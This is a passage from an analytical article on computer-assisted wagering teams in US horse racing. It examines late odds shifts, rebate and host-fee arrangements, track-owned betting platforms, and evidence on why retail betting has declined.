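T O Elvis attracted more attention because big pools were supposed to prevent large late odds changes. In 2025 the Breeders' Cup had refused to cut the teams off early, and a spokesperson told Horse Racing Nation that late odds changes "have not been an issue" in its multimillion-dollar pools (*Breeders' Cup 2025 will not cut off computer bettors*, 2025). The win pool on T O Elvis's race was $4.39 million, $700,000 of which arrived in a single update. In Thoroughbred Daily News' *It was a Great Kentucky Derby Day*, Gramm assumed that the public kept betting 5.97% of its money on the horse, which leaves about $269,000 that he attributes to one team. He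 inferred this from the size and timing of the money, and no track or betting platform has confirmed who placed it. A large pool doesn't prevent late odds changes, because the most profitable bet size grows with the pool.

By Gramm's figures, the team won about $1.6 million in the win pool. Nearly all of it came from other people who had also bet on T O Elvis. They would have collected roughly $3.4 million without the team's bet, but got about $1.8 million with it. If the horse had lost, the team's $269,000 would have gone to people who bet on the winner, minus the takeout.

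Jonathan Stettin, a professional handicapper, defended the bettors in *Elvis Did the Work. The Public Didn't. That's the CAW Story* (2026), arguing that the public was "outworked" rather than deceived. T O Elvis had won a graded race in Japan by five lengths, the replay was free to watch, and his jockey had won the Breeders' Cup Classic. The morning line of 30–1 may also have put casual bettors off, as in Green and colleagues' model.

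But research alone didn't guarantee the odds on the screen. Someone who watched the same replay and gave T O Elvis a 10% chance would have expected $1.38 back per dollar at 12.82–1, but only 69 cents at 5.87–1. The team needed the horse to have at least a 14.6% chance to break even before any rebate, and it could calculate this before betting because it knew how far its own money would move the odds.

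### Final odds and displayed odds

Late money can make the final odds more accurate and the displayed odds less useful in the same race. Suppose two horses both show 9–1, so each pays $10 per dollar, and a careful bettor thinks both are slightly underpriced. Horse A really has a 12.5% chance and horse B an 8% chance. The teams know this and back A in the last seconds. With a 16% takeout, the outcome might be:

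| | True chance | Displayed payout | Final payout | Expected return at displayed odds | Expected return at final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | 12.5% | $10.00 | $8.00 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Horse B | 8% | $10.00 | $10.50 | $0.80 | $0.84 |

The final odds are closer to both horses' true chances of winning. The careful bettor, who put a dollar on each, expected $2.05 back at the displayed odds and can now expect $1.84, because the payout shrinks on the horse she was right about and grows only a little on the one she was wrong about.

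In a stock market, a more accurate price helps the next person who trades, but a betting pool's final odds appear only after betting has closed, so no one can use them to bet on that race. Researchers can still study them, and the teams can use them to improve their models for later races.

Gramm, a serious bettor himself, told Yahoo Sports in *How algorithms are changing horse betting and outraging gamblers in the process* that he now bets about a third as much as he otherwise would on a race he likes, because he can't tell where the odds will end up. He spends as much time watching the market as studying the horses. He still rates the teams highly, and in his data, horses whose odds drop late return more than those whose odds rise.

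The gap is wider in exotic pools. In one week of May 2023, the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2023), a racing think tank that wants tighter limits on the teams, found that 56% of the money in one exacta pool, 64% in one trifecta pool and 71% in one superfecta pool became visible only in the last seconds. It picked these as striking cases, so they are not averages.

Some of the gap is avoidable. Daruty told BloodHorse that AmTote updates its odds every 10 seconds close to the start, while other tote companies still send data every 30 seconds. The Foundation points out that the daily double and pick 3 pools from earlier races have closed by then and often contain a good forecast of the final odds. If those pools imply odds of 2–1 for a horse that the win board shows at 7–1, its odds will probably fall. The Foundation wants tracks to display these implied odds next to the live ones. According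 to the Foundation, no track in North America did so in 2023.

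## Rebate deals and who profits from them

Many CAW teams lose money on their bets and still make a profit, because the platform that handles the bets gives them back part of the takeout, win or lose. As a rule of thumb, this rebate equals the takeout minus the track's host fee and a few smaller charges, according to Dan Ross, who covers computer betting for Thoroughbred Daily News.

Tracks usually keep their host fees secret. Santa Anita's became public in October 2025, when Elite Turf Club's president, Scott Daruty, gave them to BloodHorse. The track charged CAW platforms 11.75% on win bets, 8.25% on place and show bets, 10.75% on the pick 6 and 8.75% on everything else. Ross's sources said leading tracks usually charged 6% to 8% in 2024.

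### Three ways to bet $100

Takeout averages about 20% across all types of bet, or about $20 of a $100 bet. When a customer bets at the track, the whole $20 goes to the track, the purses and a few smaller recipients such as breeders. When the customer uses an ordinary betting site, the site takes a share. A California bill, *AB 1173*, limits that share to 6.5% of the money Californians bet, not counting host fees on out-of-state races.

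CAW platforms keep much less. Scott Finley, a former NYRA executive, told Ross that they charge their teams between 0.5% and 1.25% of the money bet. The table uses Santa Anita's 8.75% host fee and leaves out tote charges, which reduce the rebate slightly.

| | At the track | Ordinary betting site, Californian customer | CAW platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeout | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Kept by the site or platform | nothing | up to $6.50 | $0.50 to $1.25 |
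| Returned to the bettor | nothing | usually nothing | $10.00 to $10.75 |
| Left for the track, purses and others | $20.00 | $13.50 or more | $8.75 |

California's tracks and horsemen split host fees about evenly. After small deductions, about $4 of every $100 that CAW teams bet at Santa Anita and Del Mar goes to purses, according to Elite Turf Club. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation complained in 2023 that Del Mar's betting was growing mainly among the customers who contributed the lowest percentage to purses. Elite replies that 4% is well above what purses get from bets in Las Vegas casinos, at tracks in other states and in many off-track betting shops. CAW money helps purses if it is new or replaces bets made in Las Vegas, and hurts them if it drives away customers who bet at the track.

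The rebate depends on the type of bet. A win bet at Santa Anita carries a takeout of 15.43%, so after the 11.75% host fee only 3.68% remains to cover the tote, Elite's costs and any rebate. Daruty says teams get almost nothing back on these bets. This helps explain why teams accounted for 22.9% of all betting at Santa Anita in the year to June 2025 but only about half that share of the win pool.

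Bets with a high takeout leave more money for rebates. Del Mar deducted 23.68% from its late pick 5 in 2023. With an 8.75% host fee, nearly 15% would remain for the platform and its customer to share, so a team would in effect pay about 10% while retail bettors paid the full 23.68%. By the Foundation's count, the leading CAW accounts supplied 38% of the money in Del Mar's pick 5 pools in 2022 but about 14% in its win pools.

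Rebates can also protect teams from a price rise. When Keeneland raised its takeout, it shared the extra revenue with the outlets that took bets on its races. Most of the outlets that paid rebates then raised them, according to Daily Racing Form, so their biggest customers avoided part of the increase.

### Why a rebate increases betting

A bet that returns an average of 95 cents on the dollar loses 5% without a rebate and earns 3% with an 8% rebate. With the rebate, the team breaks even at 92 cents, so it can profit from bets it expects to return between 92 cents and a dollar, which it would otherwise have skipped.

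A rebate also gives the team a reason to bet more on horses it already liked. In the earlier $100,000 win pool, an 8% rebate raises its most profitable bet on the underpriced horse from $3,200 to about $4,570. Its expected profit rises from $387 to $697, of which $365 is the rebate. If the horse wins, the larger bet lowers the payout for everyone who backed it from $3.74 per dollar to $3.58.

Platforms usually credit rebates the next morning. Finley explained that the faster the money comes back, the sooner the players bet it again. Suppose a team starts with $1 million, bets all of it every day and wins back 90% of what it bets. With a 10% rebate, it still has $1 million after ten days and has bet $10 million. Without the rebate, it has about $349,000 left and has bet $6.5 million.

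Teams with similar rebates also compete for the same underpriced tickets. If each keeps betting until the last dollar only breaks even after the rebate, their average return before rebates falls toward 100% minus the rebate. Teams that get 10% back should therefore average about 90% before rebates. Ross's sources said the best players averaged about 92%, which Daruty called "someone really hitting it out the park". Some Elite customers did far better in some pools, averaging above 105%.

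The teams' return rate also determines who gets the money that retail bettors lose to them. The next table uses Elite's earlier example, in which the teams bet $20,000 of a $100,000 pool. It adds an 8.75% host fee and a 1% platform fee, and returns the rest of the takeout to the teams as a rebate.

| Teams' return rate | Extra loss to retail bettors | Host fees, for the track and purses | Platform's fee | Teams' profit |
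|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2,000 | $1,750 | $200 | $50 |
| 92% | $2,400 | $1,750 | $200 | $450 |
| 105% | $5,000 | $1,750 | $200 | $3,050 |

At a 90% return rate, the teams barely make money, and nearly all of the extra 2.5 cents per dollar that retail bettors pay goes to the track, the purses and the platform. The teams keep a large part of it only when their return rate is higher.

### From rebate shops to track-owned platforms

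Rebates on American races first became controversial at businesses that the tracks did not control. Getnick & Getnick's *Monitor's Final Report* (2005), by the law firm that a federal court had appointed to oversee the New York Racing Association (NYRA), describes unregulated rebate shops offshore and on Indian reservations that reportedly paid back up to 10% of every dollar bet. According to ICT News' *Innovations meet resistance*, one syndicate supplied $40 million of the $55 million bet in 2002 through a rebate shop at the Coeur d'Alene Casino in Idaho. The Meadowlands, a New Jersey track, stopped sending its races to the casino in protest.

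Some tracks objected because these customers won too much. *Trying to help handle, tracks cut off big shots* (Hegarty, 2004, Daily Racing Form) reports that Tampa Bay Downs in Florida shut out several offshore shops when its season opened in December 2003, and that its handle rose 30%. The track's general manager, Peter Berube, said the shops' customers had been beating the takeout by 30 points, which would mean a return rate of about 110% at a 20% takeout. He complained that they took money from everyday players and were "not betting it back". But the track's races also had more runners that winter, and New York City's betting shops carried the races five days a week instead of three, so the ban can explain only part of the increase in handle.

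Magna Entertainment, which then owned Santa Anita and Gulfstream Park in Florida, had the opposite experience. That winter it raised its prices to rebate shops, according to other racing officials, and off-track betting on both tracks fell by at least 14%. Hegarty (2004) reported in *Magna cuts prices for 3 rebate shops* that Magna cut the price for three shops within weeks. Like Tampa's, this case doesn't isolate the effect of price, because Magna had also withdrawn its races from most American betting sites and angry horseplayers had organized a boycott.

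In January 2005 federal prosecutors charged 17 people over an illegal gambling ring that had bet more than $200 million through rebate shops. According to the monitor's report, the shops let illegal bookmakers pass their risk to other bettors. A bookmaker who had taken bets on a horse could be ruined if it won at long odds, but he could protect himself by backing the same horse in the track's pool through a shop. NYRA cut off ten outlets, including Elite and its rival Racing and Gaming Services (RGS), although none of the ten faced charges. The ten had supplied about $300 million of betting in 2004, or 12% of NYRA's handle, according to *NYRA cuts 6 more sites* (Hegarty, 2005).

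By April, NYRA's betting from other states was down about 12%, and Oaklawn Park in Arkansas, which had also restricted the shops, was down 10%. Gulfstream, which had not cut off any shops, finished its season up 4.3%. These figures come from Hegarty (2005), *Churchill tentatively reconnects rebaters*, which also reports that Churchill Downs had already let several shops back in. NYRA's fields had shrunk slightly, which may explain some of its decline, but these results suggest that a track that acted alone quickly gave up a lot of money.

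The tracks then began to offer discounts themselves. In 2006 New York's regulator approved rebates for NYRA's account holders who bet at least $2,000 a month. The rebates ranged from 1% to 7%, with the highest rate for exotic bets by those who bet $500,000 or more. In exchange, the takeout on win, place and show bets rose from 14% to 15% for all New York bettors. According to *Bettors pay the price* (Crist, 2006), off-track betting companies would have blocked the program without this increase. Someone betting $10,000 a month got back 1.5% on win bets, while customers who bet too little for a rebate paid the higher takeout and got nothing back.

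In 2007 the rebate shops Elite and RGS agreed with TrackNet Media, a joint company of Churchill Downs and Magna, not to pay rebates to anyone who bet less than $1 million a year. In Brisnet's *TrackNet Media reaches agreements to offer rebates*, TrackNet said it wanted to limit rebates to high-volume players who brought significant new money to racing. *TrackNet imposes a limit on rebate shops* (Hegarty, 2007) adds that the shops were believed to pay host fees of only 5% or 6%. Churchill and Magna's own betting sites continued to pay rebates to people who bet far less than $1 million, so the limit also protected those sites from the shops' discounts.

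During the 2005 dispute, a lawyer for several rebate shops suggested that they would not open their books to the tracks because Magna or Churchill might open the next rebate shop. Both Churchill and the current owner of Magna's two big tracks now have CAW platforms.

### Owners and members

TrackNet's chief executive in 2007 was Scott Daruty, who now runs Elite. The table shows how far the main companies' interests overlap.

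| Owner | Racetracks include | Retail betting site | CAW platform | Tote company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stronach Group, through 1/ST | Santa Anita, Gulfstream Park | Xpressbet | 80% of Elite | AmTote |
| NYRA | Aqueduct, Belmont Park, Saratoga | NYRA Bets | 20% of Elite | agreed in July 2026 to sell its 49% of United Tote |
| Churchill Downs Incorporated | Churchill Downs, Fair Grounds | TwinSpires | Velocity | United Tote |

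Churchill Downs Incorporated (2026) announced that it was buying back the United Tote shares it had sold to NYRA two years earlier. NYRA will remain a United Tote customer through 2035. RGS is independent of the tracks, and Keeneland owns no part of any CAW platform or tote company.

When an Elite customer bets at Santa Anita, the Stronach Group receives the track's half of the host fee and most of Elite's profit, and its tote company processes the bet. Critics call this double-dipping. Daruty told Ross that the track and the platform provide different services, and that an outside platform would charge the same fee and share less information. In TrueNicks' *Balance Between CAW, Retail Market Sought in California*, he also said that owning Elite gives the tracks a direct relationship with their biggest customers.

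The platform earns much less from its own fee than the track and purses receive from the host fee. Elite's customers bet about $180 million on Santa Anita's races in 2022. At the commission rates Finley gave, Elite would have earned $0.9 million to $2.25 million on those bets, while a host fee of 6% to 8% would have brought in $10.8 million to $14.4 million for the track and purses. Elite keeps its accounts private but says its main value to its owners is the betting it brings to their tracks. If so, the incentive to admit the teams comes mostly from host fees, which every track earns whether or not it owns a platform.

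Elite had between 12 and 20 members in 2024. It does not advertise, and it had added fewer than five customers in four years while closing about as many accounts for betting too little. Members must bet at least $20 million a year, though new members get time to build up to that amount. Each account belongs to one person, even if that person hires staff. Members accept the ban on cancelled bets and undergo background checks twice a year. Elite gives each member a unique code so that tracks can trace their bets, and each track decides whether to accept them as a customer. Most of Elite's players live outside the United States, and many also bet in Hong Kong, France, Australia and elsewhere.

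The $20 million minimum matters because betting enough to qualify for the rebate can make a losing bettor profitable. Someone who bets $2 million a year without a rebate and wins back 95% of it loses $100,000. An Elite member who picks horses no better but gets an 8% rebate on $20 million makes $600,000.

Before each meet, a California track gives the Thoroughbred Owners of California a list of the host fees it charges each outlet, and betting from those outlets cannot go ahead until the owners sign. The group does not see the rebates that the platforms then pay their customers. Daruty said Elite would "politely deny" a request for the figures, though Bill Nader, the group's president, says he can estimate them from the takeout and the host fee.

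### Extra volume and retail losses

A track that admits the teams collects host fees immediately. It loses revenue later if retail bettors run out of money sooner or stop betting, and no track can easily measure that loss.

The table adds to the earlier example of a retail bettor's $100 bankroll. It shows how much is left for racing (the track, purses and smaller recipients) when the teams supply 20% of the pool and pay the same fees as before.

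| Teams' return rate | Total retail bets | Left for racing if he bets at the track | Left for racing if he uses a site that keeps 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams in the pool | $500 | $100.00 | $67.50 |
| 90% | $444 | $98.61 | $69.72 |
| 92% | $435 | $96.47 | $68.21 |
| 105% | $381 | $84.52 | $59.76 |

If the bettor bets at the track, the teams' host fees never fully cover the takeout that racing loses because his money runs out sooner. If he bets online, racing comes out slightly ahead when the teams return 90% or 92%, and the betting site bears the loss. When the teams return 105%, racing loses either way. The example assumes a fixed budget. If he instead keeps betting the same amount and adds money to cover his losses, every host fee is a gain for racing.

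Small tracks with few other customers have the strongest case for admitting the teams. According to Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* (2025), a Texas track began taking Elite's bets partway through its 2025 season. Its average daily handle rose from $122,490 in the first three weeks to $212,807 in the next six, going from 14.5% below the previous year's level to 34.2% above it. If Elite supplied the whole increase, it accounted for 42% of the betting in those six weeks. At a host fee of 6% to 8%, the added betting would bring the track $5,400 to $7,200 a day, though a small track may have to charge less.

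Texas tracks cannot sell their Thoroughbred races to betting outlets in other states, because Texas does not take part in the national racing safety authority. Sam Houston therefore had little out-of-state retail business to lose. An executive at Lone Star Park, near Dallas, said both tracks were "desperate for handle".

Lone Star admitted Elite a year earlier, and its average daily handle rose 14.4%, from $356,489 to $408,066. But off-track betting rose by about $81,000 a day, so on-track betting must have fallen by about $29,000, or roughly 10%. At a 20% takeout, the lost on-track bets had been worth about $5,800 a day. At a host fee of 6% to 8%, the new off-track bets were worth $4,900 to $6,500. The track and its horsemen may therefore have had about the same income as before, despite the higher handle. The figures don't show that Elite drove on-track customers away, but they do show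 why handle is a poor measure of a track's income when the track earns such different rates on on-track and off-track bets.

Santa Anita adjusts its host fees, which Daruty calls "the knobs, the dials we turn", to stay near its targets of a 20% CAW share and a 90% return rate. The track raised the fees for all teams before the meet that opened in December 2024, and their share settled at about 19.9%. According to TDN, Nader expected the increase to add about $1 million a year to purses. Retail betting rose about 16% from an earlier meet while CAW betting fell 1%, and Nader welcomed the retail growth. Daruty replied that bigger fields would have raised both kinds of betting anyway. The track had also run nearly 18% more races, which supports his point.

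The cost of going further became clear after the win-pool cutoff of autumn 2025, which the horse owners had demanded. CAW betting across all pools fell by nearly $8.5 million over 16 days of racing. Daruty put the loss in host fees at about $750,000, not counting any gain from retail bettors. If the teams had been getting back 90% of what they bet, retail bettors were about $850,000 better off without them. Racing would eventually collect that money if retail bettors bet it all again, but nobody has shown that they did. Scott Chaney, who heads California's racing regulator, said in Daily Racing Form's *ARCI conference panels discuss wide range of topics, including CAWs* (2026) that it was "only theory" that retail betting would make up for such losses.

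Keeneland prices each team individually. Jim Goodman, its director of wagering development, told the same conference that he regularly reviews how much each player bets and wins, then changes the host fee to limit the player's rebate. This makes sense because a flat host fee charges every team the same, even though some take more from other bettors. In a pool with a 20% takeout, a team that gets back 90% of its bets costs other bettors 10 cents per dollar it bets, while one that gets back 100% costs them 20 cents. In *I Think We've Got A Problem* (Ross 2025), Keeneland's vice president of racing, Gatewood Bell, said that CAW players pay at least as much as retail outlets in every pool. In the fall of 2025, CAW players' win betting fell 9% while the whole win pool grew 5%. Their share of all betting slipped to about 24%, and Bell wanted it somewhat lower.

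Del Mar gave its biggest customer a better price. Thoroughbred Daily News' *Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), which draws on leaked betting records and interviews with racing officials, describes a deal with a player known only as Elite 17. He made a large payment before the 2023 meet and then paid a host fee almost half that of other Elite players. Including the upfront payment, his rate was about one percentage point lower than theirs, which was worth about $530,000 on the $53 million he bet that year.

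Each additional bet incurred only the lower fee, so the deal encouraged him to bet as much as possible. Suppose the takeout is 20%, the normal host fee is 7% and the platform keeps 1%. A regular member gets a 12% rebate and breaks even on bets that return 88 cents on the dollar. At half the host fee, the rebate is 15.5% and the break-even return falls to 84.5 cents. Retail bettors then face more late money from one player, and rival teams have to compete with someone who can profit from bets that would lose them money.

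A second large player, Elite 2, had similar terms but declined the up-front payment in 2023. His betting at Del Mar dropped from about $45 million in 2021 to $13 million. The 2021 total included the Breeders' Cup, which Del Mar hosted that year, so the deal does not explain the whole drop. Elite 17's share of Elite's betting at the track rose from 36% to nearly 47%, and his bets made up roughly a tenth of all betting there that summer.

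Other tracks have received similar offers. The Foundation reported that representatives of one player, believed to be the largest in North America, offered to prepay much of the previous year's host fees in return for a lower rate on additional bets. One executive compared the offer to a "pay day loan for a struggling track". Another, at a small track, said they could not stop the teams alone and added, "I sure can't be the one to turn them away."

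Nader's group had approved the Del Mar deal in his first full year there, and he later said it had been the wrong deal for more than ten years. In 2024 Elite 17's rate went up slightly but stayed below everyone else's. Elite 17 bet $63.4 million at Del Mar that year, 46% of Elite's total there. By then the track could not easily raise his rate to what others paid, because he could move most of his betting elsewhere, as Elite 2 had done.

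## Are ordinary bettors leaving?

US betting totals show that retail betting has fallen by about two-thirds since 2003, after inflation, but they are much less useful for estimating how much of the decline the teams caused.

### Two decades of totals

Betting on US Thoroughbred races fell from a peak of $15.18 billion in 2003 to $11.03 billion in 2025. Thoroughbred Daily News' *Handle, Purses Both Fall In 2025* (2026) puts the fall after inflation at about 57%. Measuring from the peak makes the decline look larger, because betting had grown by 5.2% a year for a decade as tracks began taking bets on one another's races, according to Daily Racing Form. But even the $9.8 billion bet in 1993 would be about $22 billion in today's money, twice the 2025 total.

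The table converts the totals with the US consumer price index, which gives a slightly larger fall than 57%.

| Year | Handle | In 2025 dollars | Estimated CAW share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $15.18 billion | $26.6 billion | 8% |
| 2008 | $13.67 billion | $20.4 billion | no estimate |
| 2011 | about $10.7 billion | $15.3 billion | 10% (Elite alone) |
| 2022 | about $12 billion | $13.2 billion | one third |
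| 2025 | $11.03 billion | $11.0 billion | 25–35% |

Handle fell 5% in June 2026, according to *US horse racing wagers drop by 5% in June* (Pilling, 2026), and rose 10% in October, according to *US horse racing wagers jump by 10% in October* (Pilling, 2026). The Breeders' Cup probably contributed to the October rise, because both of its days fell in that month, while one fell in November the year before.

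The CAW shares are rougher than the totals. The 2003 figure comes from an industry study, cited by the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2020), that counted $1.2 billion bet through the six largest rebate shops, whether or not the customers used computers. The 2022 figure is the Foundation's own estimate of about $4 billion. The latest estimate is not independent of the 2022 one, because it comes from Pat Cummings, who ran the Foundation before he moved to the National Racing Alliance. He told a conference of regulators in April 2026 that as many as two dozen players accounted for 25% to 35% of handle, according to Daily Racing Form.

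Retail betting is total betting minus the teams' bets. In 2003 it was $15.18 billion − $1.2 billion = $13.98 billion, or $24.5 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2025, assuming the CAW teams' share was 30%, it was 70% of $11.03 billion, or $7.7 billion, a fall of 68% after inflation. The fall is 66% if the teams' share was 25%, and 71% if it was 35%.

Craig Bernick, the horse breeder who founded the Foundation, reached a similar figure in *Letter To The Editor*, using 2022 data. CAW betting grew from $1.2 billion to $4 billion, roughly doubling after inflation. Bernick wrote that it had tripled after inflation, but it tripled only before adjusting for inflation.

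Some of the retail decline could be relabeling, since a heavy bettor who moved from an ordinary account to Elite would no longer count as retail but would still be betting on racing. But the teams' betting grew by only $0.7–1.8 billion in 2025 dollars, while retail betting shrank by $16–17 billion, so relabeling explains at most about a tenth of the decline.

The timing of the decline weakens the case for blaming the teams. Real handle fell 42% in the eight years to 2011, or more than 6% a year, when the teams were smaller. It fell 28% in the next 14 years, or a little over 2% a year. However, the earlier period included a recession, and handle dropped 9.9% in 2009 alone, according to *Handle for 2009 hits lowest total since 1996* (Hegarty, 2010).

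### California and Del Mar

California publishes more about who bets on its races than any other state. Elite's share of betting there rose from about 3% in 2007 to about 30% in 2021 while the total amount bet shrank, according to a Financial Times analysis that Ross describes. Two accounts made most of Elite's bets.

Until 2021 the state's annual reports listed each Elite account separately, but the regulator then merged them. Its spokesman told the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2023) that some customers had complained, and that it was unfair to identify them when thousands of other bettors stayed anonymous. Cummings pointed out that the change followed press coverage of the data. Florida, which had sold the Foundation similar records, stopped answering its requests.

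*Sharks and Minnows*, the Foundation's study of the California data, compares Del Mar's betting pools in 2018 and 2022, adjusting for 18% inflation and a drop from 454 races to 408. Betting by Elite and RGS customers grew by at least 23% in nine of the 11 main pools. It rose 49% in trifectas, 78% in the pick 5, 128% in show bets (on a horse to finish in the top three) and 403% in the pick 6. Everyone else's betting fell in nine of the 11 pools, including by 15.2% in show bets and 19.2% in the pick 4. Most of these figures are per race, so the public's total betting fell by more because there were fewer races.

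If the teams drive the public out, the public's betting should hold up best in the pools where the teams bet least. The win pool fits this pattern, since Elite and RGS had their smallest share there, about 14%, and other customers' betting rose 1.6%. The pick 6 doesn't, since both the public's betting and the teams' betting grew most there. However, Del Mar had introduced a 20-cent minimum for its jackpot pick 6 in 2021, which probably attracted both groups. The data cover only eleven pools at one track, in two years on either side of a pandemic, which is too little to show whether the teams are driving the public out.

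The extra CAW money did not make up for the loss to purses. Betting on Del Mar's races generated $37,406 in purses per race in 2018 and $37,617 in 2022, a fall of 14.9% after inflation.

Elite's betting at Del Mar then dropped from about $167 million in 2021 to $113 million in 2023, according to Thoroughbred Daily News. Elite 2 accounted for $32 million of the drop, and the Breeders' Cup had inflated the 2021 total. Retail betting didn't rise enough to make up the difference, and total handle at the 2023 summer meet was nearly 11% lower than a year earlier.

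There has been no obvious recovery since, even though tracks have restricted the teams further. Retail betting at Santa Anita rose 16% after the track raised its CAW fees, but the track also ran 18% more races, so retail betting per race was about 2% lower. Daily Racing Form's *Del Mar shows handle gains during 2026 summer meet* (2026) reports that attendance fell 4% and average daily handle was $11.50 million, against $11.47 million in 2025. After inflation, handle fell slightly. The handle figures include both kinds of bettors, so a retail gain could have been offset by lower CAW betting.

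### Why people stop

Columnist Bill Finley argued in *The Week in Review* that if the teams are adding billions and handle is still flat, it "can only mean" that many regular bettors "have been driven out of the game." The totals imply that regular bettors are betting less, but they don't show whether the teams are the reason.

There is little direct evidence on why bettors leave, and neither side of the debate cites a survey of people who quit. Equibase's *Wagering on U.S. Racing Drops 3.35% in 2024* notes that some horseplayers say they have cut back or quit because of the computer teams, but it doesn't count them. The economist Marshall Gramm told Thoroughbred Daily News that he "would guess" racing was losing mostly recreational players and committed regulars, and called this anecdotal. Bill Nader, who represents California's horse owners, worries more about the serious customers just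 below the CAW level than about casual ones.

Account data show that retail customers' returns have worsened, at least slightly. Scott Daruty of Elite told BloodHorse that the return rate of all customers of Xpressbet, a retail site with the same parent company, fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2016 and 2025. His interviewer cited worse figures for people betting at the track, who had lost over 28% of their stakes at Churchill Downs' September meet and over 32% at Kentucky Downs. Daruty replied that on-track customers are mostly people on a day out, who don't care much about the takeout. Each track figure covers only one meet, so neither can show a trend.

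Higher losses cut betting automatically, because a bankroll runs out sooner. Suppose the teams' share of the pool has risen from 8% in 2003 to 30% now, while their return rate has fallen from 95% to 91%. At a 20% takeout, the effective retail takeout rises from 21.3% to 24.7%, and a $100 bankroll supports $405 of bets instead of $469. That is a 14% drop, while the actual drop was about 68%. The teams could account for most of the decline only if they also made people quit or bring less money, and nobody has measured that effect.

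The closest thing to a measurement is from 2004, when the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates, working for a racing trade association, studied what happened after Woodbine, a Canadian track, cut off two rebate shops. According to *Computer bets hurt players* (Hegarty, 2004), the effective takeout for customers outside the shops fell from 22% to 20.8%. Handle fell 5.1%, but the track's revenue rose 1.6%.

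In the study, individual rebate shops had return rates of 90.7% to 98.6% in 2003. At those rates, the two shops would have needed roughly 6% to 10% of Woodbine's handle to cost other bettors 1.2 points. Since handle fell by only 5.1%, everyone else must have bet about 1% to 6% more. One would expect an increase if retail bettors care about their losses, but this one is small, and it is a rough inference from one track in one year.

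### Other explanations

Racing's customers had plenty of other reasons to leave. Each reason should leave traces in the data that the teams would not.

If racing lost its customers to casinos and lotteries, its share of gambling should have been falling before the teams were large. That share was already falling by 2005, when gambling in the United States was a $90 billion market, according to Daily Racing Form.

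If legal sports betting drew ordinary bettors away from racing, the decline should have sped up after 2018, when the Supreme Court let states legalize sports betting, and should be worst among residents of the states that did. Computer teams would not cause a difference between states, because Ohio and Texas bettors in the same pool face the same teams. Comparing bettors by home state could therefore separate the two causes, which is not possible with national totals.

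Going by those totals, sports betting deserves less of the blame than people often assume. Legal sports bets grew from $4.9 billion in 2017 to around $150 billion in 2025, while racing handle rose 1.2% before adjusting for inflation, according to The Straight. In Australia, betting on racing reached record levels alongside sports betting. Australia has computer teams too, but much of its racing money goes to bookmakers at fixed odds, where the teams' winnings don't come out of other customers' payouts.

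Fewer races should reduce total handle but leave the betting on each race much the same, and that has happened in recent years. Daily Racing Form counted 36,207 US races in 2019, and its figures imply average betting of about $305,000 on each. *Though slight, betting handled declined once again in 2025* (Hegarty, 2026) reports 29,401 races in 2025, with an average of $375,111. The number of races fell 19%, while betting per race fell only about 2% after inflation. Estimates already put the CAW share at 30% to 35% in 2020, so growth in the teams' betting probably doesn't explain why the average held steady.

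This doesn't make the shortage of races an independent cause, because tracks drop race days partly for lack of betting, and the remaining bettors can move their money to the races that are left. Breeders are also producing fewer horses to fill races. The number of US Thoroughbred foals fell from 37,949 in 2004 to 21,500 in 2018, according to a presentation by the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2019).

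Smaller fields offer fewer combinations to bet on, so they should discourage both the teams and the public. Ross calls field size arguably the biggest influence on how much people bet on a race. But field size can't account for last year's decline, because the average barely changed, from 7.45 horses in 2024 to 7.47 in 2025.

Closures and lost broadcasts should cause sudden local drops in betting. In Illinois, betting at off-track shops fell 21% in 2025 after Hawthorne, a Chicago-area track, had trouble keeping the rights to show other tracks' races, according to the Illinois Racing Board (2026). Those customers had fewer races to bet on, regardless of how they had been doing against the computers.

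Handle in harness racing, in which horses pull a driver in a two-wheeled cart, fell 8.1% in 2025 on 2.5% fewer race days, according to U.S. Trotting News (2026). That was a steeper fall than in Thoroughbred racing. But some Elite customers bet on harness races too, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in a market without teams.

### Did the teams fill a gap?

The opposite reading is that the public was leaving anyway and the teams replaced some of its money. Rebate shops made a version of this argument in 2004, saying their customers were new to racing or were betting far more than before. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry*, a 2026 opinion piece, credits computer betting with keeping handle at its present level and estimates that handle would be only about $8 billion without it.

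The teams clearly supply a lot of money now, and the early, steep decline in public betting suggests that many customers left for other reasons. But the teams have replaced only a small part of the lost money. Their betting grew by at most $1.8 billion in real terms, while the public's fell by about $17 billion. Each dollar the teams bet is also worth less to racing than a dollar bet at the track.

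The $8 billion figure also can't show what would have happened without the teams. It rests on the assumption that retail bettors would have bet the same amount if they had lost less, and that assumption is in dispute. According to the article, the teams and retail bettors are likely to decline together as the pools shrink.

Both explanations fit the same totals. The teams may drive the public away by raising its losses, or the public may leave for sports betting or casinos, and tracks short of money then offer the teams better terms. Each can also lead to the other. For example, a track that has lost customers may admit the teams, which then increase the remaining customers' losses.

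National totals show that retail betting fell by about two-thirds and that the teams' growth offset little of the decline. These totals can't identify the cause, because every US track faced sports betting, a shrinking supply of horses and more computer betting during the same years. California's data are more useful because they separate the two groups, but they don't include a similar track where the teams' share stayed the same. The teams certainly caused a modest part of the decline, because they increase retail bettors' losses and so leave them less money to bet. The Woodbine case also suggests that retail bettors bet a little more when their losses fall. Whether the teams played a larger role depends on how many people quit because of them.

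Betting sites hold records of the same customers over many years, so they could check whether people who bet mainly into pools with a high CAW share closed their accounts sooner than similar people who didn't. So far Xpressbet's owner has released only the average return for all its customers.

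## What happened when New York slowed the computer teams

NYRA restricted computer betting in July 2021 and again in February 2026, while most other American tracks did not change their rules. Its results are the closest thing racing has to an experiment, but they are far from a controlled one. NYRA chose the timing, changed the rules only at its own tracks and decides which figures to release.

### The 2021 cutoff in the win pool

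NYRA first restricted the teams' bets on several races in a row. By the summer of 2021 it had barred them from its late pick 5, its pick 6 and the Cross Country Pick 5, which combines races from different tracks. The teams had played the pick 6 because of its jackpot. Regular customers' losing bets built up a large pot over several days, and the teams then made huge bets to win it, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *NYRA Ready to Implement New Restrictions on CAW Play*. NYRA also dropped the jackpot rules.

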